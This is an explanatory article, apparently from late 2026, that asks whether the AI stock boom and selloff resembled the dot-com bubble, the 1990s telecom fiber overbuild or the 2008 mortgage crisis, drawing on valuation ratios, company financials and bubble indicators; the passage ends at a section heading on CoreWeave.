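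On April 15, 2026, CAPE was 38.7 and the excess yield was 1.49%, according to GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026). Earnings were 2.58% of the price, which implies a bond yield of about 1.1% after inflation. By early November the ten-year bond yield had risen to 4.86% and CAPE was near 39, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an AI-assisted article. With average inflation of about 3.3%, the excess yield had fallen to about 1%.

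The same calculation gives about −1.5% for January 2000, slightly less than zero for September 1929, 1.7% for October 2007 and more than 3% for the end of 2021. In 2020 Shiller used the measure to defend high share prices, because bonds were paying less than inflation. By 2026 that defense mostly no longer applied. Compared with bonds, shares were more expensive than at the peaks of 2007 and 2022, though much cheaper than in 2000.

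### The closest earlier peak

Stock valuations in October 2026 were most like those at the start of 2022. CAPE was about midway between its level then and its level in early 2000. The forward P/E was 19, much closer to the 21 of 2022 than to the 25 of 2000, and the value of shares relative to GDP was also closest to its 2022 level.

This conclusion depends on the profit forecasts. An investor who expected earnings to return to their usual ratio to the ten-year average, and who noticed how much more bonds paid than in 2022, would have had good reason to choose 2000 as the closest match instead. The peaks of 1929 and 2007 are poor matches because CAPE was about a fifth lower in 1929, and about a third lower in 2007, than in October 2026. People who compared the selloff with either crash were mostly worried about debt.

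## Did AI companies resemble the dot-coms of 2000?

The comparison with 2000 fits the newest AI companies better than the largest ones. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, and in November 2026 Anthropic held a record initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Heavy losses and large IPOs were also familiar in 2000. But Nvidia was far more profitable than the favorite stocks of that time, and its shares were much cheaper relative to its profits.

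### The dot-com crash

The dot-coms were companies that planned to do business over the internet when it was still new to most people. The Nasdaq Composite stood at about 1,000 when Netscape, which made an early web browser, went public in August 1995. The index gained 86% in 1999 and peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. Five weeks later it was down 34%. By October 9, 2002, it had fallen to 1,114.11, 78% below its peak, and it did not set a new record until 2015. PBS Frontline's *Chart-Topping Pops* puts the loss to shareholders at $4 trillion to $6 trillion.

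Many dot-coms went public before they had made a profit. In 2000, a then-record 81% of companies holding an IPO were unprofitable, according to data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida cited in PYMNTS's *As IPOs Rise, Red Ink Fails To Deter Investors* (2018). The share reached about 83% in 2018 and no crash like that of 2000 followed, so losses among newly public companies are a weak sign of a bubble.

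The price jump on new shares' first day of trading is a better measure. They normally rise about 19% that day, according to Lamont's *Waiting for the IPO wave*. In 1999 they rose about 70% on average.

*DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2001) explains both the height of internet share prices and the timing of their fall by who was able to sell. To bet against a share, an investor borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Internet shares were hard to borrow, so their prices mainly reflected the views of optimists. Founders and employees owned most of the shares, but they had usually promised not to sell for about 180 days after the IPO, a period known as a lockup.

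Because so many companies had gone public in 1999, many lockups ended around the peak. The value of internet shares that insiders were free to sell rose from about $70 billion in November 1999 to about $270 billion at the end of April 2000, and insiders sold heavily. Ofek and Richardson found that, by one measure, internet shares did 33% worse than expected in the long run after their lockups ended.

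The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, because investors knew in advance when the lockups would end and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates in the same months.

### Cisco and Nvidia

Cisco made equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company. People who expected another dot-com crash often compared Nvidia with Cisco, because each sold equipment that the other companies in its boom needed.

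| | Cisco, March 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | about $555 billion | $5.21 trillion |
| Yearly sales | $18.9 billion | $463 billion |
| Sales growth from a year earlier | 55% | 103% |
| Yearly net profit | $2.7 billion | $261 billion |
| Profit as a share of sales | 14% | 56% |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | about 200 | about 20 |

Cisco's sales and profit are for the financial year that ended in July 2000. Excluding the costs of its acquisitions, it earned $3.9 billion, which lowers the ratio to about 140. Nvidia's figures are its reported results for the three months to October 25, multiplied by four. The market value is from Tiarsmith (2026), in *Billionaire CEO*.

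Multiplying one quarter's profit by four overstates the past year's profit of a company growing this fast. But Nvidia earned $31.9 billion in the autumn quarter of 2025, and $59.7 billion and $65.3 billion in the two most recent quarters. Even if it had earned only $31.9 billion in each of the two quarters in between, its profit for the past year would have been about $189 billion and its price-to-earnings ratio about 28.

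Cisco and Nvidia also differed in whether they were adding shares or buying them back. In December 1999 the five largest US companies were all increasing their share counts, Cisco and Microsoft especially quickly, according to Lamont's *Bubble Watch, Part 1*. That September, Microsoft's president, Steve Ballmer, had called the overvaluation of technology stocks, including Microsoft's, "absurd". Nvidia, by contrast, spent $28.1 billion on buybacks and dividends in its October quarter.

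The market was more concentrated than in 2000, when the ten largest companies made up about a quarter of the S&P 500. By June 2026 the ten largest made up more than 41%, according to puresource-news (2026), but they also earned 33% of the index's profits. Their price-to-earnings ratio was therefore about 40% higher than that of the other 490 companies, a large but not absurd premium for companies growing so much faster.

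### Profits that depend on a boom

Cisco was profitable too, but many of its customers were young internet and telephone companies spending money raised from investors. When investors stopped funding them, orders collapsed, and Cisco's sales fell 30% from one quarter to the next in early 2001. It wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and equipment and lost $1 billion that financial year. Its shares fell almost 90% from their peak and did not regain that level until December 2025.

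Nvidia also depended on a few customers that were spending very quickly. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its products in the October quarter, or 52% of its sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These companies are much richer than Cisco's customers were. But Croucher reported that the European Central Bank had found that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 at most of the US hyperscalers. They therefore could not keep increasing their spending at the same rate without outside money.

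Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers also rose, from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The goods it sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion, so it had committed to more than three years of supplies at that rate. Nvidia expected revenue to grow by about 75% in the financial year starting in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). With growth like that, the commitments would cover roughly two years. If demand fell instead, Nvidia could have the same problem as Cisco in 2001, on a far larger scale.

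Nvidia's low price-to-earnings ratio gave its shareholders some protection. If its profits halved and its share price stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 20 to 40, still a fifth of Cisco's. Profits would have to fall 90% for the ratio to reach Cisco's 200. But Cisco's profits fell by more than that, and a low ratio doesn't protect shareholders from a fall that large.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the loss-making dot-coms

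OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees, so the full loss was probably larger.

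The dot-coms that people remember as absurd did much worse. Pets.com, which sold pet food online, lost almost $62 million in 1999 on revenue of less than $6 million, or more than $10 for each dollar of revenue. It closed in November 2000, nine months after its IPO. The online grocer Webvan lost about as much per dollar of revenue and went bankrupt in 2001. Amazon lost only 44 cents for each dollar of its $1.6 billion in revenue in 1999.

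By this measure OpenAI was closer to Amazon than to Pets.com. But anyone who bought Amazon's shares at their peak saw them fall more than 90% in the crash. OpenAI's losses were also far larger in dollars, so it needed investors to keep supplying tens of billions a year. That money became harder to raise because its revenue had nearly stopped growing by early December.

Anthropic was growing faster. The company said its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. It had also been losing money. The Information reported that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024 and expected to use up $3 billion in 2025.

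Few dot-coms increased revenue on anything like this scale, but Anthropic's share price depended on expectations of much more growth. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). To justify that value at Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio of 20, Anthropic would have to earn $65 billion a year, about what Nvidia earned in its October quarter.

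### Lamont's four horsemen

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, has a test for stock market bubbles. Lamont (2024), in *No we are not in a bubble yet*, defined a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that leads people to trade an obviously overvalued asset. He looks for four signs, which he calls the "four horsemen":

- **Overvaluation:** prices are unreasonably high by historical standards and in the opinion of experts.
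- **Bubble beliefs:** unusually many investors say that prices are too high but will probably keep rising.
- **Issuance:** companies sell unusually large amounts of new shares and buy back few.
- **Inflows:** unusually many new investors enter the market.

Lamont gives issuance the most weight because he regards companies as the "smart money". Managers know their business well, and on average they sell shares when the price is too high and buy them back when it is too low. Lamont thinks all four signs were present in 2000 and 2021.

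In March 2024 Lamont saw at most a hint of overvaluation. By the turn of 2026, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, he counted three signs of a bubble: overvaluation was plausible; inflows had risen, with both foreign and small investors buying heavily; and 67% of individual investors in one survey said the market was overvalued. But companies were still buying back more shares than they sold. "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet," he told Fortune (2026) in January.

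Lamont's tone had changed by June. Analysts then expected long-term S&P 500 profit growth of 20.2% a year, above the 18.6% they had expected at the 2000 peak, puresource-news reported. Lamont called this "yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999" (Lichtenberg, 2026) and pointed to research suggesting that such high expectations tend to end in disappointment within five years.

In November Lamont put the chance that the US market was already in an AI bubble at 70%, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The main change was that companies had begun selling shares. He also thought the case for overvaluation was stronger because long-term interest rates after inflation had risen by about one percentage point, but he said the market was "not absurdly overvalued".

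Lamont's 70% is a judgment, since he has no formula for turning the four signs into a probability. The signs are also partly a matter of opinion, and they did not all point the same way in November. Bank of America's survey that month found that fund managers had made their largest cut in technology holdings since 2006, whereas in a bubble, by Lamont's definition, many professionals keep buying shares they think are overpriced.

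### How large were the 2026 share sales?

US companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the year to November 12, or 3.1% of the market's total value, according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*. In 2000 the figure was above 5%.

But SpaceX, which went public in June, accounted for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion in net issuance. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company's whole market value, although SpaceX sold only a small part of its shares. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market.

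The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion in shares, while the rest of the market, excluding SpaceX, bought back about $84 billion more than it issued. Alphabet and Meta had switched from buying back shares to selling them, and Meta planned to raise almost $98 billion to pay for AI.

A company that needs cash for data centers may sell shares even if it thinks they are fairly priced. Lamont accepts this, and points out that banks sold shares in 2009, when prices were very low, because they needed money. When Lichtenberg asked whether companies were selling in 2026 because shares were overpriced or because they had to pay for AI, Lamont said it could be both.

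His figures for earlier years also changed. At the turn of 2026 he estimated that companies had bought back a net 0.9% of the market's value over the previous year, which would be more than $500 billion. In November he put net buybacks for the year to November 2025 at $69 billion, using partly different data. If the later figure is right, buybacks had almost stopped before Lamont said "not yet", and the change during 2026 was smaller than it seemed.

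Anthropic's IPO came a week after his November count. The company sold shares at $83 each, above its proposed range, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX had initially raised $75 billion, and its total reached $85.7 billion when its banks used their option to sell more shares. The $1.5 trillion in the headline includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, which probably explains why it exceeds the $1.3 trillion valuation at the end of the first day.

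Lamont had said that a successful Anthropic IPO would make him more certain of a bubble. The IPO succeeded in that the company sold all the shares it offered at a high price during the worst week of the selloff. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors, so the IPO may also have brought new investors into the market.

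Anthropic's first day of trading was much calmer than the dot-com debuts of 1999. The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), slightly less than the usual first-day gain. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close.

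Whether two huge IPOs amount to a wave depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | 1999 | 2026 (SpaceX and Anthropic only) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of IPOs | more than 400 | 2 |
| Value of the newly listed companies, relative to the market | 5% | about 5% |
| Money raised, relative to the market | about 0.5% | about 0.3% |

Lamont prefers to measure IPO waves by company value. Before the listings, he wrote that if SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic each went public at $1 trillion, the wave would be as large as that of 1999. SpaceX and Anthropic alone were worth about $3.5 trillion, more than the $3 trillion he had assumed for all three. But he also expected a real bubble to bring hundreds of smaller IPOs, about five a week, and in November he was still waiting for them.

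The money raised is a better measure of how much buying the new shares required. It also shows how many shares had yet to reach the market. Anthropic's IPO raised only about 5% of the company's value at the offer price. If insiders agreed to a standard 180-day lockup, they can sell from May 2027. Ofek and Richardson's explanation of the dot-com crash suggests that these sales could affect the share price more than the IPO did.

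### 1997 or 2000?

Some investors agreed that AI was a bubble but thought it would last for years more. In early October, Mike Novogratz, chief executive of the crypto company Galaxy Digital, called AI "the biggest bubble of our lifetime" and told investors to invest heavily, Tiarsmith reported. He compared the moment to 1997 and argued that bubbles end spectacularly and that this one was not yet spectacular enough to end. Galaxy also rents data-center space to CoreWeave, so it had a stake in the boom continuing.

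Whether an investor sold in 1997 or 2000 made a large financial difference. The table shows how the Nasdaq Composite moved after various sale dates.

| Date of sale | Nasdaq Composite | Further rise to March 2000 peak | Change from sale to October 2002 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1996 | 1,291 | 291% | −14% |
| End of 1997 | 1,570 | 221% | −29% |
| End of 1998 | 2,193 | 130% | −49% |
| End of 1999 | 4,069 | 24% | −73% |
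| March 10, 2000 | 5,049 | – | −78% |

Someone who sold at the end of 1997 missed a tripling of the index, but at the 2002 low was still better off than someone who had held on. Short-term government debt would have earned the seller about 20% by then. By the end of 2003 the index was 28% above its end-1997 level, and the two investors were about even. Selling in 1997 was a mistake mainly for people who would otherwise have sold near the top, which few investors did.

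Lamont has made this mistake himself. In 1996 he published research arguing that the market was overvalued, and the S&P 500 then doubled and the Nasdaq tripled. He also does not treat a big IPO as a sign that the market is about to peak, since Netscape's came more than four years before the dot-com peak.

The size of the rise supports a comparison with the late 1990s more than one with 2000. From ChatGPT's release to the record high of October 6, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite rose to about 2.4 times its starting level. By June 1999, the same length of time after Netscape's IPO, it had risen by about the same proportion, and it then doubled again in nine months. But the choice of ChatGPT and Netscape as starting points is arbitrary, and two booms need not follow the same timetable.

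The AI boom also had no final surge like that of 1999. At its October record the index was up about 19% for the year, compared with 86% in 1999. Novogratz took this to mean that the best part was still ahead. It could equally mean that the boom would end without such a surge, as most bull markets do.

The selloff did not settle whether AI companies resembled the dot-coms of 2000. Between its October record and November 20, the Nasdaq Composite lost about half as much as it had in the first five weeks of the 2000 crash. Even a steep fall does not always end a boom. The index fell about 30% between July and October 1998, during a financial crisis in Russia and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund, and then more than tripled by March 2000.

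## Did data centers resemble the telecom networks of the 1990s?

The crash of 2000 also ruined many of the companies that had laid the internet's cables. They had borrowed heavily to build far more capacity than customers would pay for. AI companies spent even more on data centers, relative to the size of the economy, and their equipment goes out of date much sooner. But data-center space was still scarce in late 2026, whereas most fiber-optic cable was idle in 2002.

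### How telecom companies overbuilt

A 1996 US law opened the telephone business to more competition, and new carriers (companies that transmit calls and data) raced to lay optical fiber between cities. More than $500 billion went into fiber and wireless networks in the late 1990s, most of it borrowed, according to Wallstreetcn.

Carriers and their investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or about every three months. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that this was impossible. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. If traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994, each of the world's roughly 500 million internet users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000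 bits per second, and went online for less than an hour a day.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months was true in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading, but traffic then went back to doubling about once a year. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), an industry association traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom and a 1998 US Department of Commerce report whose data ended in 1996. Odlyzko (2010) pointed out in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* that the department credited the estimate to WorldCom's internet subsidiary, UUNET. But according to Odlyzko, UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

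In late 2000, the head of the carrier Level 3 still told analysts that the doubling of internet traffic proved there could not be too much fiber. People can easily make the same mistake with AI by extrapolating from a short period of growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in about the first four months of 2026. At that pace, it would grow 37-fold in a year.

Carriers also had a good reason to lay more fiber than they needed. Digging the trench cost much more than the fiber, so they put up to 432 strands in a cable and set most of them aside for later use. New equipment could send 80 channels of data down one strand. By late 2002, the average traffic on all US internet backbones, the main long-distance routes, would have filled less than half of one fully equipped strand.

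### How much fiber was in use?

People still often say that less than 5% of the fiber was "lit", or connected to the lasers that send data through it. Wallstreetcn repeated the figure in October 2026, but it is doubtful. Merrill Lynch estimated in 2001 that carriers had lit 35% of their fiber, and that traffic filled an average of 3% of the capacity they had switched on. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) suggests that people accepted the 5% figure for lit fiber because it was close to the 3% for traffic. However, the research firm TeleGeography thought that only 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers used only 10% of the channels on those fibers. By that count, they had lit about 1% of the network's potential.

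Merrill Lynch's utilization figure for 2002 was 10.7%, partly because the bank had changed its method. That was close to normal. According to Odlyzko's *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (2003), internet backbones usually run at only 10% to 15% of capacity. Carriers need room for busy periods and growth.

Prices are better evidence of a glut. The cost of capacity between major US and European cities fell about 70% a year for three years, according to InternetNews' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* A line between New York and Los Angeles that cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 cost less than $150,000 in early 2002. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its prices fell 70% took in 40% less (2 × 0.3 = 0.6), and its debts stayed the same.

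More than 23 large telecom companies had filed for bankruptcy by 2002, and shareholders had lost about $2 trillion. Among telecom suppliers, the equipment maker JDS Uniphase lost $56 billion in one year, then a record for any company, and the fiber maker Corning stopped production at its plants and laid off 12,000 workers (Berkeley Daily Planet, 2002).

### Four comparisons

| | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, 2026 |
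|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending relative to US GDP | about 1.2% | about 1.9% |
| Capacity in use | traffic filled about 11% of active capacity (2002) | tenants had about 98% of data-center space (2025) |
| Life of the main asset | 25–30 years for fiber | about 3–6 years for chips |
| Supplier's financing of customers, relative to its yearly sales | about 21% (Lucent) | about 9% (Nvidia) |

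US telephone and cable companies spent roughly $120 billion on their networks in 2000. In 2026, five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple) planned to spend more than $635 billion, up from $391 billion in 2025 and $227 billion in 2024, according to Wallstreetcn. Software Strategies Blog cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of about $32.6 trillion for US GDP, so the five companies' planned spending equals 1.9% of GDP.

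That figure is approximate. It includes spending in other countries and on things like Amazon's warehouses, but it leaves out Oracle and the neoclouds, and it seems to be based on plans from early in the year. AI spending was probably larger than telecom spending had been at its peak, and it was still growing quickly.

The difference in how long the equipment lasts is more worrying. Engineers design fiber to last 25 or 30 years, though a carrier may want to replace it after 10 or 15. Carriers can also make old fiber more useful by attaching better lasers to it. Most cloud companies assume in their accounts that AI servers last five or six years, but critics such as the investor Michael Burry have argued that two or three is more realistic. A chip may still work after that, but newer ones do far more with the same electricity.

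A fiber that lasts 30 years loses a tenth of its life if it sits idle for three years, while a chip that lasts five years loses more than half. The owners of unused fiber could wait for traffic to catch up, or sell to someone who would. The cheap capacity they left behind later helped Netflix, YouTube and cloud computing grow. An AI bust would leave buildings and power connections that could be useful for decades, but most of the chips would be out of date within a few years, which would end the glut sooner.

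### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

On October 14, 2026, the day the main indexes began to fall, the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that companies might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. It estimated that data-center owners needed $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. It expected them to get at most $3.6 trillion, $4.9 trillion less than they needed.

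The estimate uses Gartner's forecast that companies would invest nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Including 2025, spending totals $7.5 trillion.

Gartner expected sales of AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, apparently per year, with at most 30% going to the data centers (*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, Hong, 2026). The rest would go to companies that sell AI products but own little of the equipment. Data centers would therefore receive up to about $1.3 trillion in 2030, so a cumulative total of $3.6 trillion is plausible if the earlier years bring in less.

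Gartner's $8.5 trillion figure is harder to explain. It is only $1 trillion more than the planned spending, so Gartner seems to have assumed that owners must earn back nearly all of it by 2030, including the cost of chips bought that year. Investors normally spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use.

The table repeats the calculation that way. It assumes spending of $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, rising by $0.2 trillion a year to $1.8 trillion in 2030. It also assumes that equipment enters service the year after purchase and loses the same amount of value each year, and that owners earn 12% a year on the remaining value.

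| Life of equipment | Cost to recover by 2030 | 12% return | Revenue needed, before running costs | Value still to recover after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 5 years | $2.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| 6 years | $2.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

If the equipment lasts six years, owners need $3.8 trillion in revenue to cover it, close to what Gartner expected them to get. But they also have to pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If these costs take a quarter of revenue, owners need about $5.1 trillion with six-year equipment and $7 trillion with three-year equipment, which leaves a gap of $1.5 trillion to $3.4 trillion. That is well below $4.9 trillion, but owners would still have trillions of dollars of equipment to pay for after 2030. Gartner's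 warning about write-downs is therefore reasonable even if its $8.5 trillion figure is too high.

The result also depends on the assumption that data-center owners keep 30% of AI sales. If they kept 40%, their revenue would rise from $3.6 trillion to $4.8 trillion. Gartner also seems to have left out some benefits, such as the extra advertising that Meta sells by using AI to choose ads. And the estimate is based on companies' current spending plans. If revenue falls short, they will probably cut some of the $6 trillion, which would reduce their losses but hurt Nvidia and other suppliers.

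In a gloomier estimate, the analyst Amin Mrini, cited by Wallstreetcn, calculated that AI computing would have to bring in about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 to earn a 15% return before tax. That is more than twice the $1.3 trillion that Gartner's figures imply, and reaching it would require growth of about 68% a year for five years.

Neoclouds can sustain losses on their data centers for the shortest time, because they have no older businesses to cover those losses. Gartner expected annual spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, for a total of roughly $460 billion over the four years. It predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030.

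### Suppliers that finance their customers

Vendor financing means a supplier lends to its customers or invests in them so that they can buy its products. Lucent, the largest maker of telephone equipment, had more than $8 billion of it by late 2000, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). Its Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion of commitments at the end of that year.

In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to WinStar, a small carrier that was building a wireless network. WinStar bought equipment with the money, and Lucent counted the purchases as sales. WinStar went bankrupt in 2001. Nortel also extended $150 million of credit to NETtel. When NETtel failed, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

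Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, but lost sales hurt it more. *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, by Lazonick and March, gives its 1999 revenue as $38.3 billion. By 2002, revenue had fallen to about $12 billion, partly because Lucent had spun off two businesses.

AI companies have made many deals of this kind, which critics call "circular". In the usual version, a large company invests in a smaller one, which spends the money on the large company's products, as Tangermann (2026), in *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, explains. Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave show how it works:

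1. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares.
2. The deal was meant to help CoreWeave get land, power and buildings for data centers, which it fills with Nvidia chips. It pays for most of the chips with borrowed money.
3. Nvidia counts the chips as sales. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar after the cost of making them, so $2 billion of extra orders would add about $1.5 billion to its gross profit. The $2 billion it paid for the shares does not count as a cost.
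4. CoreWeave rents the chips to customers such as OpenAI, which had agreed by late 2025 to pay it up to $22.4 billion. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI too.
5. If CoreWeave can't find enough customers, Nvidia has promised to rent the unused capacity itself until April 2032. The agreement was initially worth $6.3 billion.

This can be good business for everyone if people want the computing power. But Nvidia's sales depend partly on its own money, and some of the demand for CoreWeave's chips comes from companies that Nvidia funds. Nvidia had already given CoreWeave a partial financial backstop when Jensen Huang said in October, as Ma reported, that CoreWeave didn't need one.

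Nvidia can afford such deals much more easily than Lucent could. Its largest announced investments in AI customers up to early 2026 were $30 billion in OpenAI, up to $10 billion in Anthropic and the $2 billion in CoreWeave. At the rate of its October quarter, these add up to about 9% of Nvidia's yearly sales and 16% of its yearly profit. Lucent's customer financing was about 21% of its yearly sales and well over a year's profit. The Nvidia figures exclude smaller and later deals and the promise to rent unused capacity.

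Nvidia also mostly buys shares in its customers, whereas Lucent lent money to its own. Customers don't have to repay shareholders, so Nvidia's investments can't push them into default. But if a customer goes bankrupt, lenders get paid first and shareholders usually get nothing.

### Was there a glut in 2026?

Most of the evidence pointed to a shortage. The property firm CBRE found that vacancy in the main North American data-center markets fell to a record low of 1.6% in the first half of 2025, and that tenants had already leased about three-quarters of the space under construction. Memory chips were so scarce in 2026 that phone and computer prices rose. In October, strong results from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, suggested that orders were still growing.

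Bank of America saw the October selloff in chip shares as a mistake, arguing that memory chip makers' shares had fallen even though their business was still good.

But a fully leased data center isn't always busy, because a tenant may lease space long before it needs it. Companies rarely publish how much of the time their chips are working, and some chips may not have been switched on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it had no powered buildings for. Elon Musk warned about stranded computing power in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026).

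Telecom companies had evidence of a shortage too. The consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 busy routes between US cities and found that on 14 of them demand had reached at least 70% of lit capacity, the level at which carriers usually add more, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut*. In spring 2002, with the industry already collapsing, the fiber maker OFS Fitel still predicted a shortage by the following winter, but none came. OFS Fitel took Merrill Lynch's figure for average use, 10.7% of capacity, and assumed that peak traffic was ten times the average, or 107% of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought the peak was only five or six times the average, or at most about 64% of capacity.

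Strong orders didn't protect equipment makers either. Around the start of 2000, Lucent reported that revenue from some of its optical equipment had more than doubled and that it couldn't make enough of certain products. But it also said that some customers were having trouble financing their purchases, according to Computerworld's *Lucent Profits Miss Lowered Analyst Estimates*. By that autumn, Lucent was increasing its reserves for bad debts because it doubted that some new carriers could pay, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter*. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash, but equipment orders collapsed because carriers could no longer raise money.

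TSMC's results and full data centers therefore show that customers wanted computing power in 2026 and could pay for it then, but not how long they could go on paying. The hyperscalers were more likely to be able to keep paying than the carriers had been, but some of them were building for AI laboratories that were losing money. In July the rating agency S&P Global warned that demand for Oracle's data centers could reverse if the leading AI developers failed to raise outside money, The Stack reported.

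Falling prices could also reduce revenue even if people used AI more. Optimists expect cheaper computing to attract so much new use that total spending rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. But the investor Citrini, also cited by Wallstreetcn, pointed to Anthropic data showing that when a task became 10% cheaper, people used AI for it only about 3% more. Revenue from that task would fall by about 7%. The data may not capture the main source of growth, since better models can do work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price. Telecom carriers had also hoped for new uses of the internet, but most of these came after the carriers had gone bankrupt.

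## Could AI debt cause a crisis like 2008?

AI debt could cost investors a great deal without causing a banking crisis. Some AI companies depended on new loans, as homeowners had before 2008, and many of the industry's obligations did not appear in company accounts. But banks had lent much less directly to the industry, and most of its lenders could not demand their money back overnight. The main unknown was how much banks had lent to the funds that financed data centers.

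### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

In the early 2000s, many US lenders sold their mortgage loans to investment banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold bonds that paid investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. Many of the loans were "subprime", meaning that the borrowers had poor credit records.

The investment banks cut each pool into tranches, layers that take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages. The bottom tranche takes the first $5 million of losses and the middle tranche the next $15 million. The top tranche loses nothing until losses pass $20 million, so a rating agency could reasonably give it the highest grade, triple-A.

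Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks combined those from many mortgage pools into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they cut into tranches again. Suppose the top 75% of a CDO also got a triple-A rating. The table shows what investors lose if all the mortgage pools do equally badly.

| Losses on the mortgages | Loss on the middle tranches | Loss on the top 75% of the CDO |
|---|---|---|
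| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 33% | 11% |
| 15% | 67% | 56% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

A CDO is safe only if some mortgage pools do well while others do badly. But house prices fell across most of the United States after 2006, and the pools lost money at the same time. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Banks owned many of these securities and had bought them mostly with borrowed money. A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts. A bank with $25 of assets for each $1 of capital has borrowed the other $24. If its assets lose 4% of their value, they are worth $24 and its capital is gone.

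The bank is in trouble well before that. After a 2% loss it has $24.50 of assets and 50 cents of capital, a ratio of 49 to 1. To get back to 25 to 1 without raising new capital, it has to shrink its assets to $12.50, which means selling almost half of them. If it sells for 4% less than it expected, it loses another 48 cents and has only 2 cents of capital left. Other banks with the same securities must then value them at the lower price, and some have to sell too.

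Short-term borrowing sped this up. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, or about $34 of assets for each $1 of capital. It borrowed as much as $70 billion overnight and needed lenders to renew those loans every day. In March 2008 lenders stopped renewing them, and the bank nearly ran out of cash within a week. When Lehman Brothers failed that September, banks became afraid to lend even to each other, and companies that had nothing to do with housing found it hard to borrow.

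Subprime mortgages totaled only about $1.3 trillion, roughly an eighth of US home loans. They did so much damage because the losses reached institutions that had little capital and had debts due the next day.

### CoreWeave's October

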